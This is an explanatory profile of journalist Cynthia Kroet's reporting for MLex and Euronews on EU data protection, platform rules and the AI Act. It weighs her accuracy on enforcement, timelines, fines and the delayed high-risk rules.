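# Cynthia Kroet's reporting on the EU AI Act and digital rules

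## Her career and the EU laws she covered

Cynthia Kroet is a Dutch journalist in Brussels who has covered European Union policy for more than a decade, much of that time as a technology reporter. She writes news reports rather than commentary. She wrote about data protection for MLex, a subscription news service on regulation, and then covered the EU's rules for online platforms and its AI Act for the broadcaster Euronews. The AI Act is the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, which sets stricter requirements for riskier AI systems. Kroet has been MLex's chief trade correspondent since December 2025.

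### From Dutch media to the Brussels technology beat

Roush (2025), *MLex hires Kroet as chief trade correspondent*, reprints a staff note on Kroet's background by Kait Bolongaro, who manages MLex's European newsroom. Kroet holds a bachelor's degree in European Studies from The Hague University of Applied Sciences and a master's in Journalism and New Media from Leiden University, and she speaks Dutch, English, German and French. She began her career at the Dutch broadcaster VPRO and other outlets in the Netherlands, according to the staff biographies in MLex's *Editorial Team*. In Brussels, she spent four years at Politico Europe and its predecessor, European Voice.

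According to MLex, Kroet covered transport policy, EU politics and Dutch politics at Politico, and technology policy became her beat only at MLex, where she worked from 2018 to 2022. The two Politico articles in her online portfolio, *Cynthia Kroet*, fit that account. Both are from 2017, one about Belgian politicians' lucrative side jobs and the other about Ayaan Hirsi Ali, who had left the Netherlands a decade earlier.

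She therefore came to technology policy in the year the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply. The GDPR is the EU law that governs how organisations may collect and use personal data. It appears to have been her main subject at MLex, since five of the eight MLex articles in her portfolio, all from 2019 and 2020, deal with data protection. The other three cover the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, the digital plans of a new European Commission, and the voluntary ethics rules that technology companies were then writing for AI.

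After leaving MLex in 2022 and before joining Euronews, she was a director in the technology team of FTI Consulting, an international consultancy that has had a Brussels office since 2003, according to Best in Brussels (2026). Such consultancies follow EU legislation for companies, advise them on how proposals would affect their business, and help them put their case to officials, lawmakers and the press. When FTI Consulting (2026) announced a later appointment to the Brussels team, it described the work as advising telecoms, media and technology clients on EU policy and planning their communications and government affairs. Its advertisement for a director's post there included leading client accounts and bringing in new business. These descriptions are general, and neither MLex's biography nor Bolongaro's note names her clients or gives the dates of her employment.

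She most probably started in January 2024. Neither account gives a month, but the oldest article on her author page, Euronews' *Cynthia Kroet*, dates from 31 January 2024 and covers a European Parliament committee vote on child sexual abuse material online. *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* (Kroet, 2024), her second article, appeared the next day and covered national governments' questions about the new Commission unit for AI. Euronews was expanding its Brussels operation at the time, and in March 2024 it held an evening of debates in the city to mark its growing EU policy coverage and open what it called its flagship newsroom.

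She led the technology coverage there, and on the social network Bluesky Kroet (2025) listed her subjects as "DSA, AI, cyber and telecom". The DSA is the Digital Services Act, the EU law that sets duties for online platforms and search engines, with the strictest rules for the largest. Of the 20 articles that Euronews lists under her name between 27 November 2024 and 10 January 2025, four concern AI policy and about twice as many concern platforms, chiefly TikTok's role in the Romanian presidential election and Elon Musk's interventions in German politics. The others include articles on a court ruling about whether a railway company may ask its customers for their titles, and on new rules for USB-C chargers. She also continued to cover Dutch politics, including the October 2025 election.

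Kroet returned to MLex on 1 December 2025 and now leads its trade and energy team, so she no longer covers technology. She moved within two weeks of the Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital laws that included a delay to parts of the AI Act. Her Euronews coverage therefore ended before Parliament and governments had decided whether to accept the delay.

### Two outlets, two kinds of reader

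MLex sells its journalism to lawyers, companies and investors who need to know what regulators will do next, and Kroet wrote her opening lines there for those readers. On the GDPR's second anniversary, in 2020, she wrote that large US technology companies "should prepare for closer regulatory enforcement in the months ahead". She opened an April 2019 article by telling companies that transfer data between the US, the EU and Japan that the three sets of rules might move closer together. She assumed her readers already knew the rules.

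At Euronews she wrote for the general public and explained more. She called the Digital Services Act "Europe's platform rules" in one of her first articles there, and described the AI Act as "the world's first attempt to regulate the technology" by risk. Her sourcing changed less. Her 2019 article on data transfers relied on meeting documents that MLex had seen, and her February 2024 article on the AI Office relied on meeting minutes that Euronews had seen.

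The two business models also affect how much of her work an outsider can read. MLex keeps most of its articles for subscribers. A typical one, Carlson (2021), *US joins methane data group in push to reduce emissions worldwide*, breaks off partway through its second paragraph and invites the reader to sign in or take a free trial. Kroet's portfolio gives only the headlines and opening lines of her MLex articles, which show what she covered and sometimes where the information came from, but seldom whom she quoted or what qualifications came further down. Her Euronews articles are free to read, and her Spanish author page, Euronews' *Cynthia Kroet*, shows that some are also available in other languages. Any assessment of her reporting therefore rests far more on her 22 months at Euronews than on her nearly five years at MLex. Euronews' topic pages list headlines without the reporters' names,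 so only a byline or her author page shows that an article is hers.

### How the EU makes a law

Most EU laws go through the ordinary legislative procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, which represents the 27 national governments, then negotiate and adopt it as equals. The Council's *The ordinary legislative procedure* calls them "co-legislators".

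Formally, Parliament acts first. One of its committees usually prepares a report, and the full Parliament then votes to approve, amend or reject the proposal. If the Council accepts Parliament's version, the text becomes law. Otherwise, the Council adopts its own position and sends it to Parliament for a second reading. According to the European Parliament, neither institution faces a time limit at first reading, and a proposal can stay there for years.

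Parliament and Council must agree on an identical text (Del Monte, 2021, *Understanding trilogue*). The main bargaining usually happens in trilogues, closed meetings between their negotiators and the Commission. A trilogue deal is provisional until Parliament and Council have both voted for it. Because the meetings are closed, a reporter depends on participants who will talk and on documents that they pass on.

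In her first Euronews article, *Lawmakers back fix absent deal to block child sexual abuse material online* (Kroet, 2024), Kroet reported that 49 of the 66 members of Parliament's civil liberties committee had voted to open talks on extending a temporary exemption from privacy rules. The exemption let companies voluntarily scan their services for child sexual abuse material. The permanent law, which the Commission had proposed in May 2022, was in deadlock, largely over orders that would force messaging services to scan encrypted messages. Kroet reported that the full Parliament still had to endorse the committee's position before negotiations with governments could begin. Parliament was asking for an extension to May 2025, and governments for another three years.

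The AI Act took a little over three years to pass. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, while Kroet was at MLex. According to European Sources Online, a database on EU affairs, the Council agreed its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023, and negotiators struck a deal on 9 December 2023. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 and the Council in May. The trilogues ended before Kroet's first Euronews byline, so her public reporting on the Act mostly covers what followed.

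### What the AI Act regulates, and who enforces it

In an August 2019 MLex article in her portfolio, Kroet asked whether the voluntary ethics rules then spreading through the industry would become "cold, hard law". They did in the EU, through the AI Act. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha notes that regulators around the world had mostly issued ethics guidelines, but the EU chose binding rules (Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*).

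The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a few practices, including manipulating people in ways that cause serious harm and some forms of social scoring, where an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and treats them worse for it.

High-risk systems rank below the banned ones, and the Act permits them under strict conditions. A system can be high-risk because it serves one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, school admissions, credit scoring or border control. It can also be high-risk because it is a product regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, as with some medical devices and machinery. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and show that the system meets the requirements before selling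 it.

A third group of systems faces only transparency requirements. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must normally disclose that it is artificial. Most other systems, such as spam filters, face no specific requirements.

This scheme fits poorly with general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, because they can be used for many tasks and so can't be classified by a single use. The Act therefore gives them a separate chapter. Their providers must document how they built the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and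 protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how providers can meet these duties.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models and its rules for high-risk systems can both apply to one product. If a company builds a recruitment tool on another firm's GPAI model, the model's provider is responsible for the model, and the company is responsible for the tool as a high-risk system.

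They would also answer to different authorities. The Commission supervises GPAI models through its AI Office, described in the European Commission's *European AI Office*. National market surveillance authorities check most other AI systems, so that part of the Act depends on each of the 27 governments appointing and staffing an authority. For a banned practice, a company risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a GPAI provider up to €15 million or 3%.

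### The timetable of 2024

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but hardly any of its duties applied that day. Lawmakers staggered them over three years, according to *Application of the AI Act*, a timeline from the Belgian telecoms regulator BIPT, and *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), from KAN, a German body for occupational safety and standards.

| Date in the 2024 text | What begins to apply |
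|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans, and a duty on companies to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties for GPAI models, the rules on supervisory authorities, and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | The rules for high-risk systems in the listed uses, the transparency duties, and most of the rest |
| 2 August 2027 | The rules for high-risk systems in regulated products |

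GPAI providers had legal duties from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2026, when the article allowing those fines began to apply. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 had until August 2027 to comply.

These dates were still in law when Kroet left Euronews at the end of 2025. The EU changed some of them in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union. The rules for high-risk systems in the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the amended text of *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

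## Data protection and online platform rules

Kroet's MLex articles on the GDPR cover the national authorities that enforce it. Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a legal basis for every use of personal data. This can be the person's consent, the need to carry out a contract with them, or a "legitimate interest" of the organisation that the person's rights don't outweigh. Her best-documented story from those years was about a company that had none of these legal bases.

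### The Twoo fine

On 19 May 2020 the Belgian data protection authority published a decision against a social network that had encouraged members to invite their friends, according to Lexgo's *Belgium* (2020). The authority fined the network €50,000. It did not name the network, as the Belgian technology news site Computable pointed out. A day after the announcement, Kroet identified it as Twoo, a Belgian-based platform owned by Match Group, the company behind Tinder, Hinge and OKCupid.

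The law firm Osborne Clarke (2020) also named the company as Twoo in a note on the case that July. It called Twoo a foreign company, but Kroet's "Belgian-based" fits the procedure better. In a cross-border case, the GDPR gives the lead to the authority of the country where the company has its main EU base, and Belgium's authority led this one. The *Summary Final Decision Art 60* (2022) of the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, lists more than 20 others that had a say in the case.

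The Autorité de protection des données' *Décision quant au fond 25/2020 du 14 mai 2020* (2020) replaces the names of the company and its site with letters, but describes the invitation feature in detail. A member could let Twoo read an address book held with Outlook, Gmail or Facebook. Twoo then stored every contact on its own servers, including people who had never joined, and offered to email them an invitation, with all the recipients selected in advance. The site had 4.5 million active users a month, a third of them in the EU, and 33 employees.

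Twoo argued that its members had consented and that an invitation to a friend was a personal message. The authority rejected both arguments. The GDPR exempts what people do in their private lives, but that exemption protects the member, not the company running the service. A member also cannot consent on a friend's behalf. Members' own consent was also invalid while the consent boxes were ticked by default, because the GDPR requires a person to take a positive step.

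Legitimate interest was the harder question. Osborne Clarke explained that the authority accepted that wanting more members is legitimate in itself, but Twoo collected more data than it needed and could not justify how long it kept them. Twoo could lawfully have checked an address book against its membership list and then deleted the data at once, which the authority called "compare and forget". The authority conceded that the limits of legitimate interest had been open to debate, but still fined Twoo because the company had relied on consent and could not switch to another basis afterwards, and because it had known of a problem since October 2018. The fine was less than half a percent of Twoo's annual turnover, which was above €10 million.

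The fine appears to have stood, but the record is inconclusive. Belgian privacy fines were vulnerable on appeal at the time. A month earlier, Kroet (2020) had reported in *Belgian retailer sees EUR10,000 privacy fine annulled by appeal court* that judges annulled a penalty because of the regulator's procedure, without disputing the underlying issues. According to the Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2020*, companies and others brought 11 appeals against the authority's decisions in 2020, and the court annulled five of those decisions entirely and two in part.

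The same report lists a pending appeal beside a €600,000 fine on Google, but none beside the Twoo decision. MLex's *Belgian DPA issued EUR885,000 in fines in 2020* (2021) still listed the Twoo penalty in June 2021, long after the 30-day appeal period had ended. There is some doubt because the court had revoked €57,000 of fines in cases the authority did not name. That total could include only one €50,000 fine, and it need not be Twoo's. The authority had imposed at least three fines of that size in the spring of 2020, and an insurer that received one on the same day as Twoo went to court, according to the judgment in Hof van beroep Brussel (2020).

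### Marketing, Covid-19 registers and data transfers

In an interview for Kroet's February 2020 article on Finland, the country's deputy data protection ombudsman told MLex that the office investigated every complaint it received and so had "many ongoing and parallel investigations" into direct marketing. The law is unusually strict on direct marketing, since anyone can object to it at any time without giving a reason, and the company must then stop using their data for it. Separate EU privacy rules generally require consent before a company sends marketing emails or texts to individuals, with an exception for existing customers. In Belgium, too, more inspections in 2020 concerned direct marketing than any other subject.

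During the pandemic, governments ordered restaurants and bars to register their customers so that health officials could trace infections, which left small businesses holding lists of names and phone numbers. Kroet reported that authorities in Germany, Belgium and the UK were watching these businesses closely but concentrating on advice. The authorities had issued no fines, though a customer's complaint could lead to an audit.

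Businesses usually had a clear legal basis for keeping such a register, since the law required it. But they could not freely reuse the data for other purposes, and the Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit received questions about whether cafés could use their registers for marketing. Local rules also differed on how long to keep the data. The authority wrote guidelines for Belgian municipalities after finding that a gym might have to keep its customers' details for two weeks in one town and three in another.

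Kroet's April 2019 article covered the GDPR's limits on data transfers between the EU, the US and Japan. It reported that Japan planned to propose a "data security" pact among the three at its next summit with the EU, according to meeting documents MLex had seen. The GDPR lets personal data leave the EU freely only for countries whose protection the Commission has found adequate. For other countries, the exporter must provide safeguards, usually by contract. The Commission had found Japan's protection adequate in January 2019. Its finding for the US was narrower, covering only companies that signed up to the Privacy Shield principles.

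The "further alignment" later in 2019 that Kroet mentioned in her opening line was Japan's hope, and no three-way pact followed. Japan instead won support at the G20 summit that June for a looser principle it called "data free flow with trust". The most important of the three routes, between the EU and the US, became less secure in July 2020, when the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield because US surveillance programmes could reach Europeans' data beyond what was strictly necessary. A new EU-US arrangement replaced it only in July 2023.

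### The forecast of May 2020

On the GDPR's second anniversary, when large US technology companies had mostly escaped significant fines, Kroet forecast closer enforcement "in the months ahead". The headline was more cautious, with only a suggestion that the companies "might" see more action.

There were grounds for it. That same week Ireland, where most of these companies have their EU headquarters, had sent the other authorities its draft decision on Twitter. Ireland fined Twitter €450,000 in December 2020, and Belgium had fined Google €600,000 in July, both small sums for such companies.

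The French authority also imposed much larger penalties that December, fining two Google companies a total of €100 million and Amazon €35 million. The law firm Derriennic (2020) counted these among the heaviest fines that any European data protection authority had imposed. France issued them under its cookie rules, which derive from an older EU directive and not from the GDPR. Large GDPR fines on US technology companies began the following summer.

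| Date | Company | Authority | Fine | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Amazon | Luxembourg | €746 million | Targeted advertising |
| September 2021 | WhatsApp (Meta) | Ireland | €225 million | Information given to users |
| September 2022 | Instagram (Meta) | Ireland | €405 million | Children's data |
| November 2022 | Facebook (Meta) | Ireland | €265 million | Data scraped from profiles |
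| January 2023 | Facebook and Instagram (Meta) | Ireland | €390 million | Legal basis for personalised advertising |
| May 2023 | Facebook (Meta) | Ireland | €1.2 billion | Transfers to the US |
| August 2024 | Uber | Netherlands | €290 million | Transfers to the US |
| October 2024 | LinkedIn (Microsoft) | Ireland | €310 million | Legal basis for personalised advertising |
| December 2024 | Facebook (Meta) | Ireland | €251 million | Data breach |

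The table lists fines of €200 million or more up to the end of 2025, in the amounts the authorities originally imposed. Several companies challenged theirs in court. Kroet was right to predict enforcement, but it came later than she suggested. The Amazon fine came almost 14 months after the anniversary, which is a long time for "the months ahead". If the French cookie fines count, her prediction came true within seven months. That reading is also fair, because she predicted "enforcement" without naming a sum or a law.

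Much of the delay came from procedure. France and Belgium could act quickly against Google in 2020 because neither case went through the lead authority. Cookie rules fall outside the lead-authority system, and Google itself held that its search engine did too. In GDPR cases within the system, the lead authority must show its draft decision to the other national authorities, and the European Data Protection Board settles any dispute. This slows cases down and can also increase the fine. Ireland had proposed €30 million to €50 million for WhatsApp before the other authorities objected.

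In 2020, Ireland opened an inquiry into how Tinder, which has the same owner as Twoo, handles requests to see or delete personal data. Six years later it was preparing a fine of €8 million to €11 million, according to Global Dating Insights' *Ireland Data Protection Commission Plans GDPR Fines for Tinder*.

### Zalando, ChatGPT and the 45 million threshold

The Digital Services Act avoids some of this delay because the Commission itself supervises the largest services. Two of Kroet's 2025 articles for Euronews were about which services belong in that group. One covered a court ruling that the fashion retailer Zalando must comply with the Act. The other reported that ChatGPT might face the Act's strictest rules.

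The strictest tier covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Every six months, a service must publish its average number of monthly active users over that period. The tier's rules apply only once the Commission designates a service, which then has four months to comply. The service must assess and reduce the risks it poses to society, such as those to elections or children. It must also pay for an independent audit every year and give researchers access to data. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

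Zalando disputed how the Commission counted its users. It sells its own stock and also lets other retailers sell through its site, and only the second activity makes it a platform under the Act. The Commission designated it in 2023 on the basis of more than 83 million monthly users. Zalando put the number at about 30 million, based on the other retailers' share of its sales. On 3 September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission could count all visitors, because Zalando could not tell which of them had seen other retailers' offers. The company said it would appeal to the Court of Justice, but an appeal does not suspend its duties. Amazon lost its challenge to designation in November 2025.

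A service can reach the threshold of 45 million monthly EU users quickly, as ChatGPT's search feature did. OpenAI publishes a figure for this feature alone, which looks things up on the web. The feature averaged 11.2 million EU users a month in the six months to October 2024, 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025, and 120.4 million in the six months to September 2025, more than two and a half times the threshold.

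It remained unclear whether ChatGPT fell within the top tier of the Digital Services Act, which covers both search engines and platforms that spread users' content to the public. A chatbot that writes a private answer is not clearly either. The Commission could designate only ChatGPT's search feature, as a search engine, or try to include the whole service. It was still assessing the matter at the end of 2025. Designation would add to OpenAI's duties under the AI Act.

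Kroet left Euronews just before the Commission began fining companies under the Digital Services Act. The Commission issued the first fine in December 2025, ordering Elon Musk's network X to pay €120 million, according to a French-language bulletin by the law firm DWF (2025). It fined the Chinese shopping platform Temu €200 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to DWF's *Actualites nouvelles technologies* (2026).

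### Lobbying and a contested appointment

In the autumn of 2025 Kroet reported that technology firms' EU lobbying budgets had reached a record. That October, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, put the total at €151 million a year, up by a third from €113 million in 2023. They added up what companies and trade associations declare in the EU's transparency register, so the total's accuracy depends on those declarations. The total also does not show what the money achieved.

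She also covered the deadlock over appointing the European Data Protection Supervisor, who checks how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Parliament and the Council jointly choose the supervisor from a Commission shortlist. Wojciech Wiewiórowski's five-year term ended in December 2024. National governments wanted to keep him, while Parliament's civil liberties committee preferred Bruno Gencarelli, a Commission official. Critics objected that Gencarelli would be supervising a former employer. With no agreement, Wiewiórowski stayed on under a rule that keeps the supervisor in office until a successor arrives, and he was still in the post at the end of 2025.

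### Digital rules in the trade talks

By the summer of 2025, Kroet was also writing for Euronews about growing tension between the US and the EU over digital laws. The two sides had just reached a trade deal at Turnberry, Scotland, that capped US tariffs on most European goods at 15%. In a joint statement that August, they promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The Commission maintained that its platform laws were not negotiable.

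Kroet continued to cover the dispute on the trade beat. In March 2026 she and her colleague Oscar Pandiello reported that Parliament had approved its position on the deal after several delays, under an MLex headline that referred to "much uncertainty" ahead. A week later she wrote that EU governments had questions about how to exchange sensitive data safely under the Commission's economic security strategy.

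*Turnberry enters year two as EU-US trade talks move beyond tariffs* (Kroet and Pandiello, 2026) described a harder second phase a year after Turnberry. The EU wanted lower US tariffs on €150 billion of its exports, and Kroet and Pandiello expected Washington to press for changes to EU technology rules in the same talks. They described the two demands as being on a "collision course". Their opening referred to digital rules in general, without singling out the Digital Services Act or the AI Act.

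## The AI Act's adoption and the preparations to enforce it

### From ethics guidelines to a proposal

Kroet wrote about a possible EU law on AI 20 months before the Commission proposed one. In *Europe effort to enact ethical AI rules could lay groundwork*, an August 2019 MLex article on whether voluntary ethics rules would become law, she told companies to expect legislation "no later than February". Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, had promised it within her first 100 days. The article has no byline, and its sections on Australia, South Korea and the US suggest that colleagues contributed, but Kroet lists it in her portfolio.

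Von der Leyen's written programme committed her to "legislation" on AI, as Kroet had reported. By 16 January 2020 the commitment had loosened. Claims Journal (2020) described it as a pledge to present "a new legislative approach" and expected a white paper in mid-February. On the same day, Kroet wrote for MLex that telecoms and technology companies expected the Commission's digital plans, including rules on AI, in the coming weeks. In February the Commission published only a white paper, a consultation document on possible rules. It proposed the AI Act in April 2021, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Understanding the EU's risk based approach to regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

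The 2019 article holds up better on the debate over what such a law should contain. A group of 52 experts, only four of them ethicists, had written the EU's voluntary guidelines, and about 300 companies were testing them. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, told MLex that industry had heavily shaped the result, although he still thought the guidelines were the best in existence. He wanted firm prohibitions on, for example, lethal autonomous weapons and social scoring. The AI Act bans some forms of social scoring but does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

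Kroet's portfolio contains nothing on the negotiations over the Act between 2021 and 2023. She was still at MLex when they began and may have written about them for subscribers. She had left by June 2023, when Parliament adopted its position, and Newman and Wallace (2023) wrote MLex's commentary, *Stage set for EU's AI Act to be wrangled into law*. The trilogues ran from that month to December, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*. Kroet was probably at FTI Consulting for some or all of them, and there is no basis for crediting her with Euronews's coverage of them.

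### The vote of March 2024

Kroet had been at Euronews for about six weeks when Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions. In *Lawmakers approve AI Act with overwhelming majority* (Kroet, 2024), she quoted the two members who had led Parliament's work on the Act. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, called it "a historic day" and said the main task now was to put the law into practice. Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, wanted the EU to promote its rules among like-minded countries.

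Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of Digital Europe, which represents technology companies, was worried about red tape. She said that only 3% of the world's AI "unicorns", private start-ups worth more than $1 billion, came from the EU, and that private investment in AI was about 14 times higher in the US. That gap existed before the Act, so the figures reflect the disadvantage European companies already had and don't measure what the law would cost them. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC thought the Act should have gone further. She expected it to help consumers bring joint claims, and urged governments to give the new regulators enough resources.

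The article's dates were less reliable. Kroet expected the Act to enter into force in May 2024 and the GPAI rules to follow in May 2025. The Council approved the Act that May, but the law could enter into force only 20 days after publication, and the EU did not publish it until 12 July (European Parliament, 2024). The Act entered into force on 1 August, which pushed back the later deadlines.

Kroet also wrote that the duties for high-risk systems would apply after three years. The text that Parliament had just approved set two years for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and three only for systems in regulated products. The error probably came from Parliament's press office. *European Parliament adopts the AI Act*, a summary published by Privacy Laws & Business, also gave 36 months and referred readers to Parliament's press release. Kroet repeated the three years in two articles in October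 2024, months after the final text was published. By July 2025 she was giving the correct date of August 2026.

### Parliament's monitoring group

Both October articles were about a group of lawmakers who would monitor how the Act was working. *European Parliament's legal committee seeks involvement in AI group* (Kroet, 2024) reported that the Legal Affairs committee wanted to join the internal market and civil liberties committees in the group. Parliament's committees had already fought over the AI Act in 2021, and two ended up sharing the lead. Kroet explained that such groups question the Commission and companies, and examine the detailed rules the Commission adopts under a law. They mostly meet in private.

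On 14 October, Bertuzzi (2024) reported for MLex, in *European Parliament's civil liberty committee clears AI working group*, that the former Belgian prime minister Sophie Wilmès was the favourite to lead Parliament's AI working group with Benifei. Two days later a Parliament spokesperson told Kroet that the post had gone to Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal elected that summer, as she reported in *MEPs Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei picked as European Parliament's AI overseers* (Kroet, 2024). In January 2025 Benifei and the head of a similar group for the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, gave their first feedback. They found that the implementation of the two laws lacked transparency and resources, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament's monitoring groups note lack of transparency and resources*.

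### The withdrawn liability rules

The AI Act sets duties for companies but does not provide compensation for people harmed by an AI system. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier for them to sue. A claimant usually has to prove that someone was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which is difficult when only the company knows how its system works. Under the proposal, a court could order the company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. In some cases it could also presume that the fault had caused the harm unless the company proved otherwise.

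In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the AI liability proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Axel Voss, the German Christian Democrat in charge of the proposal in Parliament, called this a "strategic mistake" in *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission* (Kroet, 2025). He told Kroet that AI companies would now face a patchwork of 27 national systems. Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner who presented the plan, said the Commission might keep the proposal if Parliament and governments committed to serious work on it over the next year.

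A week later, Euronews published *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules* (Kroet, 2025). The headline overstated the vote. The internal market committee had voted to keep working on the proposal, but Kroet explained in the article that the Legal Affairs committee was in charge and had not decided. Voss's party was also split. His colleague Andreas Schwab wanted to focus on the AI Act and revisit liability in two years.

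Technology companies argued that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, already covered AI. Consumer groups wanted the extra rules. They had some support from Parliament's research service, which warned that large language models such as ChatGPT might fall outside the product liability rules.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, defended the withdrawal before the Legal Affairs committee in April. As Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*, Virkkunen objected that a directive would not produce uniform rules, because each country writes it into national law in its own way. That is true of every directive, and it is a reason to propose a regulation, which applies directly in all countries, rather than to have no liability rules. She also said the Commission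 wanted the AI Act fully in place before it proposed anything new, which was a stronger reason, at least for the timing.

In March, a Commission official told lawmakers that the final decision on whether to scrap the AI liability rules would come by August, according to *EU Commission to decide whether to scrap AI liability rules by August* (Kroet, 2025). EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) dates the withdrawal to a Commission meeting on 16 July, although the official notice followed on 6 October. On 3 December, two days after Kroet's return to MLex, the Legal Affairs committee voted against challenging the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert.

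### Who would supervise AI

With the liability rules gone, people harmed by AI depended more on the authorities enforcing the AI Act, but many governments were late in appointing them. Six months after the deadline of 2 November 2024, Italy and Hungary had still not named the bodies that protect fundamental rights (Kroet, 2025, *Italy and Hungary fail to appoint fundamental rights bodies under AI Act*). These bodies, which include equality and data protection authorities, can demand the documentation a company must keep under the AI Act when they investigate a case such as discrimination in hiring.

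Three days later, she reported in *Three months before deadline, EU countries not ready for AI oversight* (Kroet, 2025) that at least half of the 27 countries had not made clear which market surveillance authority they would appoint. They had until 2 August to notify the Commission, and they also had to pass laws setting penalties and giving the authorities their powers. But an AI Office official told Kroet that about 95% of governments had chosen a structure and started making appointments. Both could be true, because a government can choose a structure long before its parliament approves it.

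The plans varied widely. Spain had created a new AI agency and Poland was preparing one, while Denmark had picked its existing Agency for Digital Government. Germany seemed likely to choose its Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy. Kroet expected the Netherlands to extend the work of its privacy authority, and in the same passage she wrongly described the GDPR as the AI Act's legal basis. The AI Act is a separate law based on the EU treaty's articles on the single market and data protection.

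Kroet's warning about delays was, if anything, too mild. In EDRi's *The European Commission and Member States must keep AI Act national implementation* (September 2025), 31 civil society organisations complained that almost no country had met its August obligations. These groups were campaigning for strict enforcement, but a Commission survey supports them on national laws. Bertuzzi reported in *Most EU countries won't have national AI laws ready before 2026* (2025) that only two of the 17 countries that replied had passed theirs. In March 2026 most governments were still working out how to enforce the Act, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap*.

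Kroet asked two specialists about the problem for *Is Europe ready to police AI?*, an explainer published on 1 August 2025, the day before the deadline. Artur Bogucki of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, was not surprised by the delays. Authorities needed people who understood AI, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and particular industries, and had to compete with companies to hire them. He also expected uneven enforcement, especially on biometric identification, because governments disagree about how far to restrict it. This could cause the same fragmentation as under the GDPR.

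Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, agreed that penalties would vary. The Act sets maximum fines but no minimum, and lets each country decide whether to fine public authorities. But she doubted that companies would gain much by choosing a lenient country, because market surveillance authorities can act against any product entering the EU market. This differs from the GDPR's lead-authority system. Her reasoning applies less to police and border forces, which do not sell products across the EU and can be fined only if their own governments allow it.

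Kroet wrote that breaches of the Act could cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, but that maximum applies only to banned practices. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for breaking the high-risk or transparency rules, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities false or misleading information. She was right that smaller companies face lower fines, since their limit is the smaller of the two amounts. The error had little practical effect that August, when the bans were almost the only rules that national authorities could enforce. But a company relying on her account to prepare a recruitment tool for 2026 would have put its maximum fine at more than twice the real figure.

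### The delay to the high-risk rules

The high-risk rules depend on technical standards, which were also late. For example, the Act requires a suitable level of accuracy but leaves the methods for measuring and documenting it to the standards. Authorities must presume that a system complies if it follows a standard recognised by the EU. The European standards bodies missed their spring 2025 deadline for finishing the standards.

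Many companies wanted a longer pause. On 3 July 2025, Kroet reported in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) that the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips and Siemens, had asked von der Leyen for a "two-year clock-stop". The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) put the number at 46. The companies wanted to postpone both the high-risk duties and the GPAI duties, which were due to begin a month later. Mistral, a French signatory, develops GPAI models, so it was asking to delay rules that were about to apply to it.

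The Commission publicly refused on 4 July, when its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that there would be no pause, no grace period and no "stop the clock". Six days later, Kroet reported in *EU waiting for companies to sign delayed AI Code* (2025) that the Commission was considering a delay after all, but only for high-risk systems and only if the standards were not ready. She cited one unnamed source, in a short paragraph near the end of the article, which was about the code of practice.

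The claim had more support than that suggests. At a meeting of ministers on 5 June, Virkkunen had said that the EU "should not rule out postponing some parts" of the Act if standards and guidelines were late, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Kroet's article followed this earlier sign of a delay and specified which duties the Commission had in mind. The article is also consistent with Regnier's denial if he was ruling out only the general pause that the company chiefs wanted. Still, anyone who relied on the denial alone would have been badly prepared for what followed.

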